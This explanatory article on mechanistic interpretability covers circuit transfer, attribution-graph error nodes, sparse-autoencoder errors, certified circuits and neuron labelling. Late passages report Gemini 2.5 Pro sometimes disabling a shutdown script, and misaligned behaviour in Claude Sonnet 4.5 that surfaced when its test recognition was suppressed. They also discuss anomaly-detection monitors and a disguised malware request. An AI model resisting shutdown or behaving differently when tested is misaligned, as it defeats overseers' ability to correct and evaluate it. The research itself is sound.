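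The circuits seemed to be specialised. In the four larger models, those for rare words were bigger. Two circuits from the same band also shared more connections, on average, than two from different bands. In the largest model, however, the difference was small, with two circuits sharing 38.5% of their combined connections if they came from the same band and 36.6% if they came from different bands. Even within a band, repeating the search on a new sample of prompts changed about 44% of a circuit's connections.

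Next, the researchers tested whether the differences had any effect on what the circuits do. They started with a core of connections that appeared in all five conditions, and added the connections that appeared in only one. If those extra connections handle rare words, they should help mainly with rare words. The measure was:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions ÷ gain on the condition the connections came from

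A value of 1 would mean that the connections help equally everywhere. It was 0.81 in the smallest model and 0.97 in the largest, so the connections aren't specific to one frequency band. They are still useful, since adding the same number of random connections hardly helped. Only 1% to 2% of them appeared in all three searches on their own band.

The connections common to all five conditions recovered only part of the circuit's accuracy, from 71.4% in the smallest model to 13.7% in the largest. A larger core of connections shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% in every model except the smallest. Interchange interventions also indicated that the internal representations from different bands could replace one another. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialization, and suggest that the search picks one of many circuits that would do equally well.

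Finding no difference is informative only if the test would have detected a real one, so the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the two rules depended on different groups of components. The researchers' usual procedure detected differences in both the connections and the function of the circuits in all six.

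The paper states limits to its negative result. Depending on the model, the transfer test could reliably detect an accuracy advantage only if it was at least 0.013 to 0.026. The circuits also don't distinguish between positions in the text or between features inside a component, so they wouldn't reveal specialisation at those levels. Ignoring position matters for other tasks, because the IOI circuit's problem with a repeated "Mary" came from heads acting at a position that the circuit had left out.

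A single mechanism can also handle differences in word frequency easily, since copying a rare word requires the same steps as copying a common one. A smaller study of subject-verb agreement gave similar results, but it too varied only word frequency.

### Why failed transfer is better evidence than different wiring

The two papers studied different changes to the prompts, so their conclusions don't necessarily conflict. One argues that a single task can involve several mechanisms, and the other that many circuits can amount to one mechanism. Both regard comparing connections as too weak a test to determine whether there is one mechanism or several.

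Suppose a model can send the same information along either of two routes, and one is enough. A search on one set of prompts might keep one route, while a search on another set keeps the other. The circuits would look different, but each would work on both sets. In Rai and colleagues' results, the overlap between two circuits reveals little about whether they transfer. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for the seven pairs that failed both ways. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant had an overlap of 0.58.

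If a circuit fails on new prompts, it must lack something that helps the circuit found on those prompts. Redundant routes can't easily explain the failure, because either route alone would have been enough.

When a circuit for one type of input fails on another type but the reverse does not happen, one circuit may contain more of a shared mechanism, which is a simpler explanation than two separate mechanisms. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' largest model, circuits for rarer words got 92.1% of the predictions right on more common words, but circuits for more common words got only 71.7% right on rarer ones. Under Rai and colleagues' rule, this would probably count as one-way transfer. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits, which contain most of the connections in the common-word circuits.

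The same reasoning applies to name order in IOI. In *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits grouped by sentence template. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that this study didn't test whether the circuits transfer. In Rai and colleagues' data for GPT-2 small, they transfer in one direction. The circuit found on prompts that mention John first scored 0.55 on prompts that mention Mary first, close to the 0.59 scored by the Mary-first circuit. The Mary-first circuit scored 0.52 on John-first prompts, where the John-first circuit scored 0.85. It would be reasonable to try the John-first circuit on both orders before proposing two explanations.

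Circuits may fail to transfer in both directions even if the model uses one mechanism for both variants. Rai and colleagues warn that if the model is much less accurate on one variant, a drop may reflect that variant's difficulty rather than a different mechanism. Keeping exactly 5% of the connections could also leave out different parts of one large mechanism on different prompts. Researchers can check for this by testing whether larger circuits still fail. The case for dividing the explanation is strongest when both directions still fail by a wide margin and repeated searches on the same variant produce circuits that transfer to each other.

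### Dividing the algorithm

Besides dividing a circuit, which only lists components and connections, researchers can divide the algorithm they attribute to the network. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) assign different causal models to different inputs. A causal model here is a simple algorithm whose steps researchers try to match to the network's internal values. This approach trades off how many inputs the explanation covers against how accurate it is on them.

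Take an invented example with 1,000 inputs. Algorithm A correctly predicts 95% of interchange interventions on 400 of them. Algorithm B predicts 90% on another 300, and neither gets more than 50% on the last 300. The researcher could make any of these claims:

| Claim | Inputs covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, where it works | 400 | 95% |
| A and B, where each works | 700 | 93% |
| A and B, with the rest assigned to either | 1,000 | 80% |

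None of these claims is wrong, but reporting only the accuracy makes the narrowest one look best. Someone predicting what the network will do on a new input also needs to know that the 95% applies to fewer than half of the inputs. If the researcher chooses the middle row, the report should say that the other 300 inputs remain unexplained.

An explanation of how models do arithmetic may need to be divided much further. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) argue that language models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. For example, one heuristic might favour answers ending in 0 when both numbers end in 0, and another might favour answers between 55 and 65 when the numbers are around 10 and 50. Neither alone is enough to work out 10 + 50, but together they pick out 60.

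Several of these heuristics can apply to the same sum, so they don't sort the prompts into separate groups as two circuits for two sentence types would. The transfer tests described above also wouldn't detect them. Rai and colleagues found that addition circuits for different wordings were almost interchangeable, but the smallest part of their circuits is a whole attention head or MLP, and one MLP could contain many heuristics. The circuits can therefore transfer well even if the model has no general method for adding.

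### Can enough divisions fit anything?

One objection to dividing an explanation by input type is that this can rescue any explanation. Whenever a circuit fails on some prompts, a researcher can call those prompts a separate type and find another circuit for them. At the extreme, every prompt has its own circuit and no explanation fails, but researchers still don't know how the model will handle a new prompt.

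The problem is worse if the researcher chooses the best circuit for each prompt after seeing the scores. Suppose each circuit has a 50% chance of matching the model on any given prompt, and these chances are independent. With five circuits, the chance that at least one matches is:

1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.97

An explanation that consists of five poor circuits would appear to cover 97% of the prompts.

One test of a proposed division is to compare it with random ones. Rai and colleagues split the same prompts at random into the same number of groups and found a circuit for each. Any advantage that comes merely from having several circuits should also appear with these random groups. Their grouping method does clearly better than random grouping for different tasks, but the evidence within tasks is weak. Among the seven pairs that failed in both directions, where differences should be easiest to find,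 the method produced a clear boundary in four, compared with two for random groups.

Another reply is to require a rule that assigns each new input to a type before anyone checks which explanation fits it. For example, anyone can tell whether a new prompt belongs to the type "questions about the last item in a list", and the explanation for that type can then fail on it. "Prompts on which circuit 3 does well" doesn't qualify, because circuit 3 does well on those prompts by definition. Groups found automatically don't come with a usable rule. Rai and colleagues say it is still an open question how to assign new prompts to their groups, and what to do with groups that people can't describe.

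The rule should also predict results other than the scores that suggested it. If the model treats the ends of a list differently from the middle, interchange interventions at the ends should have different effects from those in the middle, as they did in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' experiments. Rai and colleagues offer no comparable evidence for dividing IOI into names and letters. The circuits fail to transfer in three models, which is a good reason to suspect two mechanisms, but the paper doesn't describe what the models do differently when the people are called X and Y.

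## When may failures be treated as noise?

Researchers can also leave an explanation unchanged and accept that it will be wrong on some inputs. This is probably the most common response to failure, although papers rarely present it as one. Wang and colleagues published the IOI circuit with 13% of the model's score unaccounted for. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on name position, even the better of the two locations had an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70%, meaning that about 30% of swaps did not have the predicted result.

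One reason to accept such gaps is that scores vary between samples. Suppose an explanation correctly predicts 90% of all possible swaps. Its score on a random sample of 200 will usually be between 86% and 94%, so a drop from 91% to 88% needs no other explanation. On a sample of 20,000, the score will usually be between 89.6% and 90.4%, but about one swap in ten still fails, and sampling doesn't explain why. A language model computes the same logits each time it gets the same input (apart from tiny rounding differences), so a swap that failed once will fail again. Anyone who calls these failures noise is judging that their causes aren't worth describing.

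Treating failures as noise is often reasonable. An explanation that included every small influence on every prompt would be about as hard to understand as the model itself. Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule, because the differences between molecules average out. Similarly, if the influences an explanation omits are small, unrelated to one another and equally likely to push either way, they will mostly cancel out, and a short explanation will predict almost as well as a long one. But researchers have to check that the omitted influences meet these conditions.

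### Error nodes in attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Anthropic that explains how a model handles a single prompt and records what the explanation leaves out. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they appear to respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the output of the model's MLPs as a sum of features, each meant to stand for one concept, such as Texas. They replace the MLPs with these features and call the result a replacement model.

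The replacement is far from exact. For a small 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. To avoid trivial prompts, the test included only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features reconstructed the MLP outputs with a normalised error of 21.7%.

To study one prompt, the researchers calculate the difference between the real MLP outputs and the reconstructed ones, and add it back as "error nodes". The corrected replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature, error node and input token influences the later features and the output. Error nodes have no inputs, so a researcher can't trace them further back as they can with features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues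 (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, say that they include these nodes to show more precisely how incomplete their explanations are.

The error nodes guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence for the explanation. Ameisen and colleagues instead use two scores. Completeness is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the prompt without relying on an error node. One of their example graphs has a completeness of 0.80 but a replacement score of 0.61.

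The second score is lower because the share lost to error nodes compounds at each step. Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from feature A, A gets 80% of its input from feature B, and B gets 80% of its input from the prompt. Error nodes supply the rest each time. Completeness is 0.80, but only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% of the influence on the output can be traced back to the prompt.

The graphs are too large to read in full, so the researchers also remove the least influential nodes and count their influence as unexplained. They report these figures for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

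| Pruning threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness falls at every pruning step, by only four points when the graph shrinks from 236 nodes to 137, but by twelve when it shrinks from 55 to 27. The figures show no point at which the removed nodes stop being noise and start being part of the mechanism. The researchers prune to make the graphs readable, and their default setting typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

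Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, and the researchers say that even there they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. For example, they found features for a planned rhyme word in about half of the rhyming poems they studied. For the other half, they can't tell whether the model didn't plan or their features missed the plan. If researchers can attribute every missing feature to the tool, an explanation can't clearly fail on a new poem.

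The unexplained part can also be largest on the inputs that matter most. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware that Ameisen and colleagues had disguised with scrambled spelling and random capitals. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. They note that such text is very different from typical prompts, and that their features probably reconstruct the model's activity on it poorly.

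Error nodes also don't count everything that is missing, because the method takes the model's attention as given. For a question about the year World War II ended, with three options, the graph showed that the model picked B because a feature had marked B as correct. It did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct, because that step depended on attention. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score and still omit the most interesting step.

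### Does the remainder have a pattern?

The simplest check is whether the failures cluster. Suppose 100 of 1,000 swaps fail, and the prompts come from ten templates with 100 swaps each. If failure had nothing to do with the template, each template would have about 10 failures and rarely more than 17. A template with 40 failures is a type of input the explanation doesn't cover. The IOI circuit's failures on prompts that mention kisses and necklaces were found in a similar way.

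This check depends on guessing the right way to group the inputs. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses a check that doesn't require this guess. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activity as a sum of a few features. It is similar to the network behind attribution graphs, but it reconstructs the activity at one place in the model instead of predicting what the MLPs will add. Researchers call the part it fails to reconstruct "dark matter".

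Engels and colleagues took about 247,000 samples of activity from versions of Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They used 150,000 of the samples to fit linear rules that predict the SAE's error, and tested the rules on the rest. A linear rule makes its prediction from a weighted sum of the numbers in the activity. In most layers, the rules explained 70% to 95% of the variation in the size of the error, though they did worse in the first and last few layers. Predicting the error itself, including its direction, was harder, and the rules explained 15% to 72% of the variation, depending on the SAE.

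The error can't be strictly random, because it is the activity minus the SAE's output, and the SAE computes its output from the activity. But the researchers were surprised by how much of the error such a simple rule could capture. Their SAEs shrank the activity by about 10%, but that doesn't fully explain the result. If an SAE always returned 90% of the true activity, the error would be a tenth of the activity and perfectly predictable. The predicted error would then point in the same direction as the activity, with a cosine similarity of 1, but they measured about 0.5.

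They then split the activity into three parts:

activity = SAE output + linear error + nonlinear error

The linear error is the part of the error that their rule predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. The linear error was smaller in SAEs with more features, which suggests that it contains features the smaller SAEs had not learned. In the middle layers, the nonlinear error stayed about the same as SAEs grew, provided they used the same number of features at a time. If that trend continues, making SAEs larger will not remove the nonlinear error.

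The nonlinear error looks more like noise than the linear error does, but the evidence that the two differ in kind is modest. New SAEs trained on each type of error left 59% of the variation unexplained for nonlinear error and 54% for linear error. The features learned from nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. A better way of choosing which features to use reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. SAE outputs from earlier components of the model predicted 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error.

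The nonlinear error does damage even though it has little visible pattern. When Engels and colleagues replaced the model's activity with the SAE's output, the model's predictions got worse, and both types of error contributed roughly in proportion to their size. They also cite Gurnee's 2024 finding that SAE errors harmed predictions more than random changes of the same size. Two follow-up studies found that this difference disappeared when the random changes pointed from one real activity pattern towards another. So the errors are about as harmful as other changes that resemble real activity.

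Some of the remainder comes from using one SAE for too many kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared SAEs trained only on clinical text with general-purpose ones for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. On clinical text, the specialised SAEs left a smaller error, and less of it was linear. The general-purpose SAEs had evidently missed structure that an SAE could have learned, so it would be wrong to treat all of their error as noise.

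Another part of the remainder may come from the limit on how many features the SAE can use at once. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) analyses an SAE that can use K features at a time when the activity varies equally in k independent directions. The SAE can recover at most a share of the variation on the order of K × log(k) ÷ k. With 50 features and 4,000 directions, that is about 10%. The other 90% would remain even if the SAE did as well as its design allows, so a large remainder doesn't prove that the SAE has missed a concept.

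Researchers haven't settled how much of the real remainder is of this kind. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, says that a dense component in the activity has been proposed as an explanation but not identified in a trained model. It also warns that papers use "dark matter" for several quantities, so their percentages aren't always comparable. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, an Alignment Forum post, says that newer methods have made no progress in understanding the error, which may be irreducible.

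### When small errors add up

Even when the part of a model's behavior that an explanation leaves out has no pattern, it can keep the explanation from supporting a guarantee. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used explanations to prove minimum accuracy for one-layer transformers without MLPs that output the largest number in a list.

A proof could consist of running the network on every possible input, which would take 100 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 99. A good explanation makes the proof shorter by covering many inputs at once. For example, if the network works by attending most to the largest number, the researcher can prove that this mechanism favours the right answer by at least a certain amount, and then show that nothing else in the network can outweigh it.

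The remainder matters in the second step. The proof has to hold for every input, so the researchers assume that each unexplained part takes the most damaging value, which they call pessimal ablation. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer ahead by 1.0, and 100 unexplained parts each add or subtract 0.02. The proof then has to assume that the unexplained parts subtract 2.0 in total, which is more than the right answer's lead.

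| Assumption about the 100 parts | Combined effect | Does the right answer stay ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Each is equally likely to help or hurt, independently | Typically about 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 either way | Almost always |
| All of them hurt | 100 × 0.02 = 2.0 against | No |

If the signs are random and independent, the chance that the unexplained parts cancel the whole lead is about one in 3.5 million. But the proof can't rely on random signs, so it has to allow for a loss of 2.0 and can't guarantee the right answer on any input. It would have worked with 49 unexplained parts, because they could total at most 0.98, which is less than the lead.

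A pattern in the errors could lower the worst case. If the researcher could show that the errors from 50 of the parts always cancel those from the other 50, the worst case would be 0. Without a pattern, the proof has to either examine the parts in more detail, which makes it longer, or add up their worst cases. Errors without structure are therefore the hardest to deal with when proving something about every input, even though they are the easiest to ignore when predicting average behaviour. The researchers identify the accumulation of such errors as a key obstacle, and suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with arguments about typical cases.

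Typical-case arguments depend on the unexplained parts being independent and on nobody searching for inputs where their effects add up. Researchers can't assume either condition holds. For example, the IOI circuit's worst errors were so far above the average that they are hard to reconcile with many small independent errors.

Errors can also grow from one layer to the next. Ameisen and colleagues changed the activity in both the corrected replacement model and the original, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger sets of features reconstructed the model's activity better but were slightly worse at predicting the direction of these effects and clearly worse at predicting their size. So researchers can shrink the remainder on ordinary inputs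 without better predicting the effects of changing the model's activity.

### Leaving out unstable components

Errors also arise when researchers choose what goes into a circuit, since a few different prompts can produce a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, propose a way to keep only the components whose selection doesn't depend on a handful of examples. Their procedure works with any automatic method of finding circuits:

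1. Make a reduced dataset by deleting each example with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Find a circuit on the remaining examples.
3. Do this 1,000 times and count how often each component is selected.
4. Include components that are selected almost always, exclude those that are selected almost never, and make no decision about the rest.

With a threshold of 95%, the method includes a component selected in 990 runs and excludes one selected in 10 runs. It abstains on a component selected in 600 runs, and the final circuit also leaves that component out.

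The certificate says that each decision to include or exclude a component would stay the same if someone added, removed or replaced up to r examples in the original dataset. It holds with 99.9% confidence, and r comes from this formula, rounded down:

r = log(1.5 − threshold) ÷ log(deletion probability)

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, the result is 1.17, so the certificate covers one change. To cover five changes at the same threshold, the researchers would have to delete about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset, although they reach a radius of 59 in some experiments.

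The certificate covers only which components are selected and doesn't establish that the circuit is faithful. A method that returned the same wrong circuit for every dataset would get a perfect certificate. The researchers therefore also tested the circuits' accuracy. The figures below are for the best-performing circuit size on each test. The image classifier is ResNet-101, and ImageNet-A consists of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

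| Test | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| GPT-2 small, IOI on changed prompts | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| GPT-2 small, harder IOI on changed prompts | 79% | 85% | 91% |

Certified circuits are also smaller than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, they kept 34% of the components, while ordinary circuits kept 70%. On the original IOI prompts, they matched the ordinary circuit's perfect accuracy with fewer than half as many connections.

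Anani and colleagues read the higher accuracy as a sign that certified circuits capture the concept better, but the circuits look worse as explanations of the model. The full classifier gets 7% of the ImageNet-A pictures right and the certified circuits get 94%, so the circuits clearly don't describe what the model does with those pictures. The researchers also test each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%.

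The excluded components help explain the difference. In the circuit for digital watches, the components the method keeps respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those it abstains on respond to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues call spurious cues. Hands and wrists may be bad evidence that a picture contains a watch, but if the classifier relies on them, an explanation of the classifier should include them.

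Like the competition method that removed connections with an unstable sign, this procedure can lose components that matter only on rare inputs. Suppose a dataset includes three romantic sentences, and the search selects a certain head whenever at least one of them remains. If each sentence has a 60% chance of being deleted, the search selects the head with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78%. This is between 5% and 95%, so the method abstains and drops the head, even though its instability was a clue to when it matters. Researchers could therefore use the list of abstentions to check which examples each of these components depends on.

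Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model. They also point to another kind of certificate, by Hadad and colleagues (2026), which holds the circuit fixed and guarantees its faithfulness under small changes to the input. This kind is more relevant to failures on new inputs, but so far it works only for small models and simple image datasets.

### Using the remainder as an alarm

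Researchers could treat the inputs that an explanation doesn't cover as warnings instead of ignoring them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment, has proposed a way to do this called mechanistic anomaly detection. Researchers would first explain why a model behaves as it does on a set of inputs where they trust it. For each new input, they would check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's behaviour. If it doesn't, they would flag the input even if the output looks normal.

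ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, set out the idea in 2022. In a standard example, an AI system guards a diamond and reports what a camera sees. On trusted inputs, the camera shows a diamond because the diamond is there. If someone puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the camera still shows a diamond, but for a different reason. A monitor could detect this by checking the reason, but not by checking only the picture.

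An explanation used this way doesn't have to cover every input, but the part it leaves unexplained on trusted inputs must be small or at least predictable. In the example graph with a replacement score of 0.61, researchers could not trace 39% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. If other prompts are similar, an alarm that went off for any untraced influence would go off all the time. The monitor would need a baseline for how much is normal, and the finding that the size of an SAE's error is largely predictable from the activity might help set it.

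Such an alarm might pick up prompts like the disguised malware request. The attribution graph couldn't explain the refusal, but its many error nodes showed that the prompt was unusual. However, a harmless message full of typing errors might have the same effect. A monitor that checks a million prompts a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false alarms daily. Raising the threshold would reduce them, but at any threshold, an abnormal mechanism could go unnoticed if it added too little to the unexplained remainder to trigger the alarm.

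### How much understanding is enough?

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving SAEs and measuring progress by how closely they reconstructed a model's activity. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team calls this a tactical mistake. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable but isn't realistic, and nobody knew what researchers could do with one that was better but still imperfect. The team says it learned far more from tests on specific tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar inputs, and this mostly proved false.

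The Google DeepMind team now judges methods by whether they help with a "proxy task", an objective test connected to a real safety goal. In a companion post, the researchers say that interpretability can have a significant impact without near-complete understanding. In one of their examples, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown came first, the model always complied. This confirmed their prediction, although they had explained almost nothing about the model's internal steps.

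Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the more demanding goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay giving his personal view. He argues that people who don't know why a fix works can't tell when it will stop working, whereas a deeper understanding may carry over to future models or at least help them anticipate the fix's failure. He compares shallow methods to repairing software by toggling settings until the problem goes away.

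Gao also argues that progress in ambitious research can be measured. Researchers could replace a model's activity with what their written explanations predict, or apply causal scrubbing, and see how much the model's performance suffers. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so he proposes using weaker versions and gradually making them stricter. His group's recent circuits contain about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, whereas the IOI circuit's 26 heads have 1,664 channels, or 64 each. The group also replaces all activity outside the circuit with averages over general training text instead of prompts from the same task, which removes more information. But the group trained new models designed to be easier to interpret, so the results don't show that an existing model can be explained as simply.

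The best objection to Gao comes from a comment on his essay. The commenter argues that researchers can't answer even one question about a model with certainty, because they would have to show that no hidden structure in the model makes the answer wrong, and a model contains too much detail for that. They could settle for strong but inconclusive arguments. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this, but now thinks self-repair and negative heads make such arguments hard to give in practice. The commenter also asks why anyone would still call the goal ambitious if it is only to be more reliable than the pragmatic methods.

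The strongest objection to the pragmatic position is that a method that works on today's task may later stop working without any sign that it has. The DeepMind team acknowledges part of this. It describes a lie detector that scores very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but misses strategic deception. It advises researchers to keep testing on different distributions and to change the task when it no longer tracks the real goal. This helps only with failures that researchers think to test for. Another commenter on Gao's essay adds that using an interpretability method to correct a model gives the model an incentive to hide what the method detects. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, also objects to judging such methods by a chosen downstream metric.

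The two positions are closer in practice than their titles suggest. Nanda's team doesn't want ambitious research to stop, and it accepts making and confirming predictions about a model as a proxy task. Gao agrees that research needs regular empirical feedback. They disagree mainly about whether researchers left with a large unexplained remainder should try to explain it next or work on something else.

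How much can be left unexplained also depends on the claim. An incomplete explanation can be enough to show that a mechanism exists, because researchers can confirm the mechanism by intervening in the original model. Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs. Showing that a model has no dangerous mechanism is much harder, because one could be in the unexplained part.

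Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the DeepMind team uses as its main example, involved both kinds of claim. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activity, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. This showed that the original score of zero was misleading, without requiring a full account of the model. If the rate had stayed at zero, the researchers would have had to rule out that the model was still recognising the tests in a way the subtraction missed.

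## What happens when a neuron or feature responds to inputs its label does not cover?

To stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from recognising tests, researchers subtracted a direction they had labelled as representing test recognition. The result would mean much less if the direction also represented something else. Most explanations of large models depend on labels like this, because nobody can understand a graph of neurons or features without knowing what each one responds to.

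Researchers usually label a neuron in four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of text or images and record how strongly the neuron responds to each item.
2. Sort the items by the strength of the response.
3. Read the top ten or twenty.
4. Write down what they have in common.

Researchers label the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the same way they label neurons, by reading the inputs that activate them most. The method is quick, but it leaves out nearly all the data. In a collection of 58,645 sentences, the top ten make up 0.02%, so the label is a guess about how the feature responds to the rest.

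The top examples also can't show how often the neuron stays silent when the label applies. Suppose a researcher labels a neuron "song titles", and a full check of 10,000 sentences gives these invented results:

| Sentence | Neuron fires | Neuron is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a song title | 30 | 70 |
| Does not mention one | 30 | 9,870 |

Half the sentences that make the neuron fire don't mention a song (false negatives), and the neuron doesn't fire on 70% of the sentences that do mention one (false positives). A researcher who checks only the 20 strongest responses will miss both errors if all 20 sentences mention a song. A broader label, such as "music", might reduce the false negatives but would probably add false positives.

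### One neuron, several datasets

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) showed how much a neuron's label can depend on the dataset used to choose it. BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018. In one dataset, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in its final layer seemed to be about song titles. When the neuron was tested on the 58,645 Wikipedia sentences mentioned above, the top sentences had nothing to do with songs. A researcher using only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the label.

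The survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023) reports that Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets, so neuron 221 was not unusual. They saw the same effect in directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't solve the problem.

A label can miss some of the inputs a neuron responds to because sentences from different datasets form separate clusters in BERT's activity. The sentences that activate a neuron most may therefore share a topic because they come from the same small cluster, not because the neuron detects that topic. People who write labels can also see patterns that aren't there. But the survey notes that some directions kept a consistent relationship with word frequency across datasets, so the activity isn't meaningless.

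Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice by using The Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Each set of top examples came from at least two parts of it. The paper also studied neurons that raise the probability of one particular next token. These neurons should have the same effect in any context. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text.

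### Silent where the label applies

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated a label as the claim that a neuron responds to all inputs that involve a concept and to no others, and tested for both kinds of error. The labels came from an OpenAI project in which GPT-4 had described the neurons of GPT-2 XL. Even the labels with the highest confidence scores had high error rates. Huang and colleagues also used interchange interventions to test whether the neurons carried the concepts the model was using, and found little or no evidence that they did.

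Features from SAEs have problems similar to those of neurons, although they were supposed to have cleaner meanings. Anthropic's early work on SAEs produced a feature that seemed to stand for God. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that such features turned out to be much vaguer on closer study, and that a "God" feature might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God.

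Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied the opposite error in *A is for Absorption*, in which a feature seems to fit its label but does not respond to some of the inputs the label covers. They looked for features that detect a word's first letter, which is a good test because it is clear which words start with S. One feature responded to words starting with S, but not to "short". A separate feature responded to "short", and its output also contained the information that the word starts with S. They call this feature absorption.

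This happens because training penalises an SAE both for reconstructing the activity badly and for using many features at once. If the SAE has separate features for "starts with S" and "short", it has to use both on the word "short". If the "short" feature also supplies the first letter, the SAE needs only that feature, and the reconstruction is just as good. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in many SAEs, and changing the SAEs' size or the number of features they use at once did not solve the problem.

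*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption when the SAE is trained to reconstruct the activity from small subsets of its features as well as from the full set. This training forces the general features to work without the specific ones, but it makes the reconstruction slightly worse.

Researchers can check the cause of the exception in the label "words starting with S, except 'short'", even though it looks like it was added to save the label. Absorption implies that whenever the S feature doesn't activate on a word starting with S, another feature does and supplies the first-letter information. If no such feature exists, the label has failed.

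### The cat and car neuron

The best-known case of a neuron responding to inputs outside its label is unit 4e:55 (number 55 in layer 4e) of InceptionV1, an image-recognition model Google built in 2014. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported that it responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They considered whether these shared some subtle property. But when they generated images to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, they saw cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so they concluded that it was polysemantic, meaning that it responded to several unrelated things.

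The theory of superposition later offered a reason why such neurons exist. A network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons can give each concept a combination of neurons. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a version with two neurons and five concepts. The numbers below place five invented concepts evenly around a circle.

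| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Apple | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Bridge | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| Violin | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| Rain | 0.31 | −0.95 |

A later part of the network checks for a concept by multiplying each neuron's activity by that concept's number for the neuron and adding the two results. If only a dog is present, the sum is 1 for "dog", 0.31 for "apple" and "rain", and −0.81 for the other two concepts. Ignoring sums below 0.5 leaves only "dog", which is correct.

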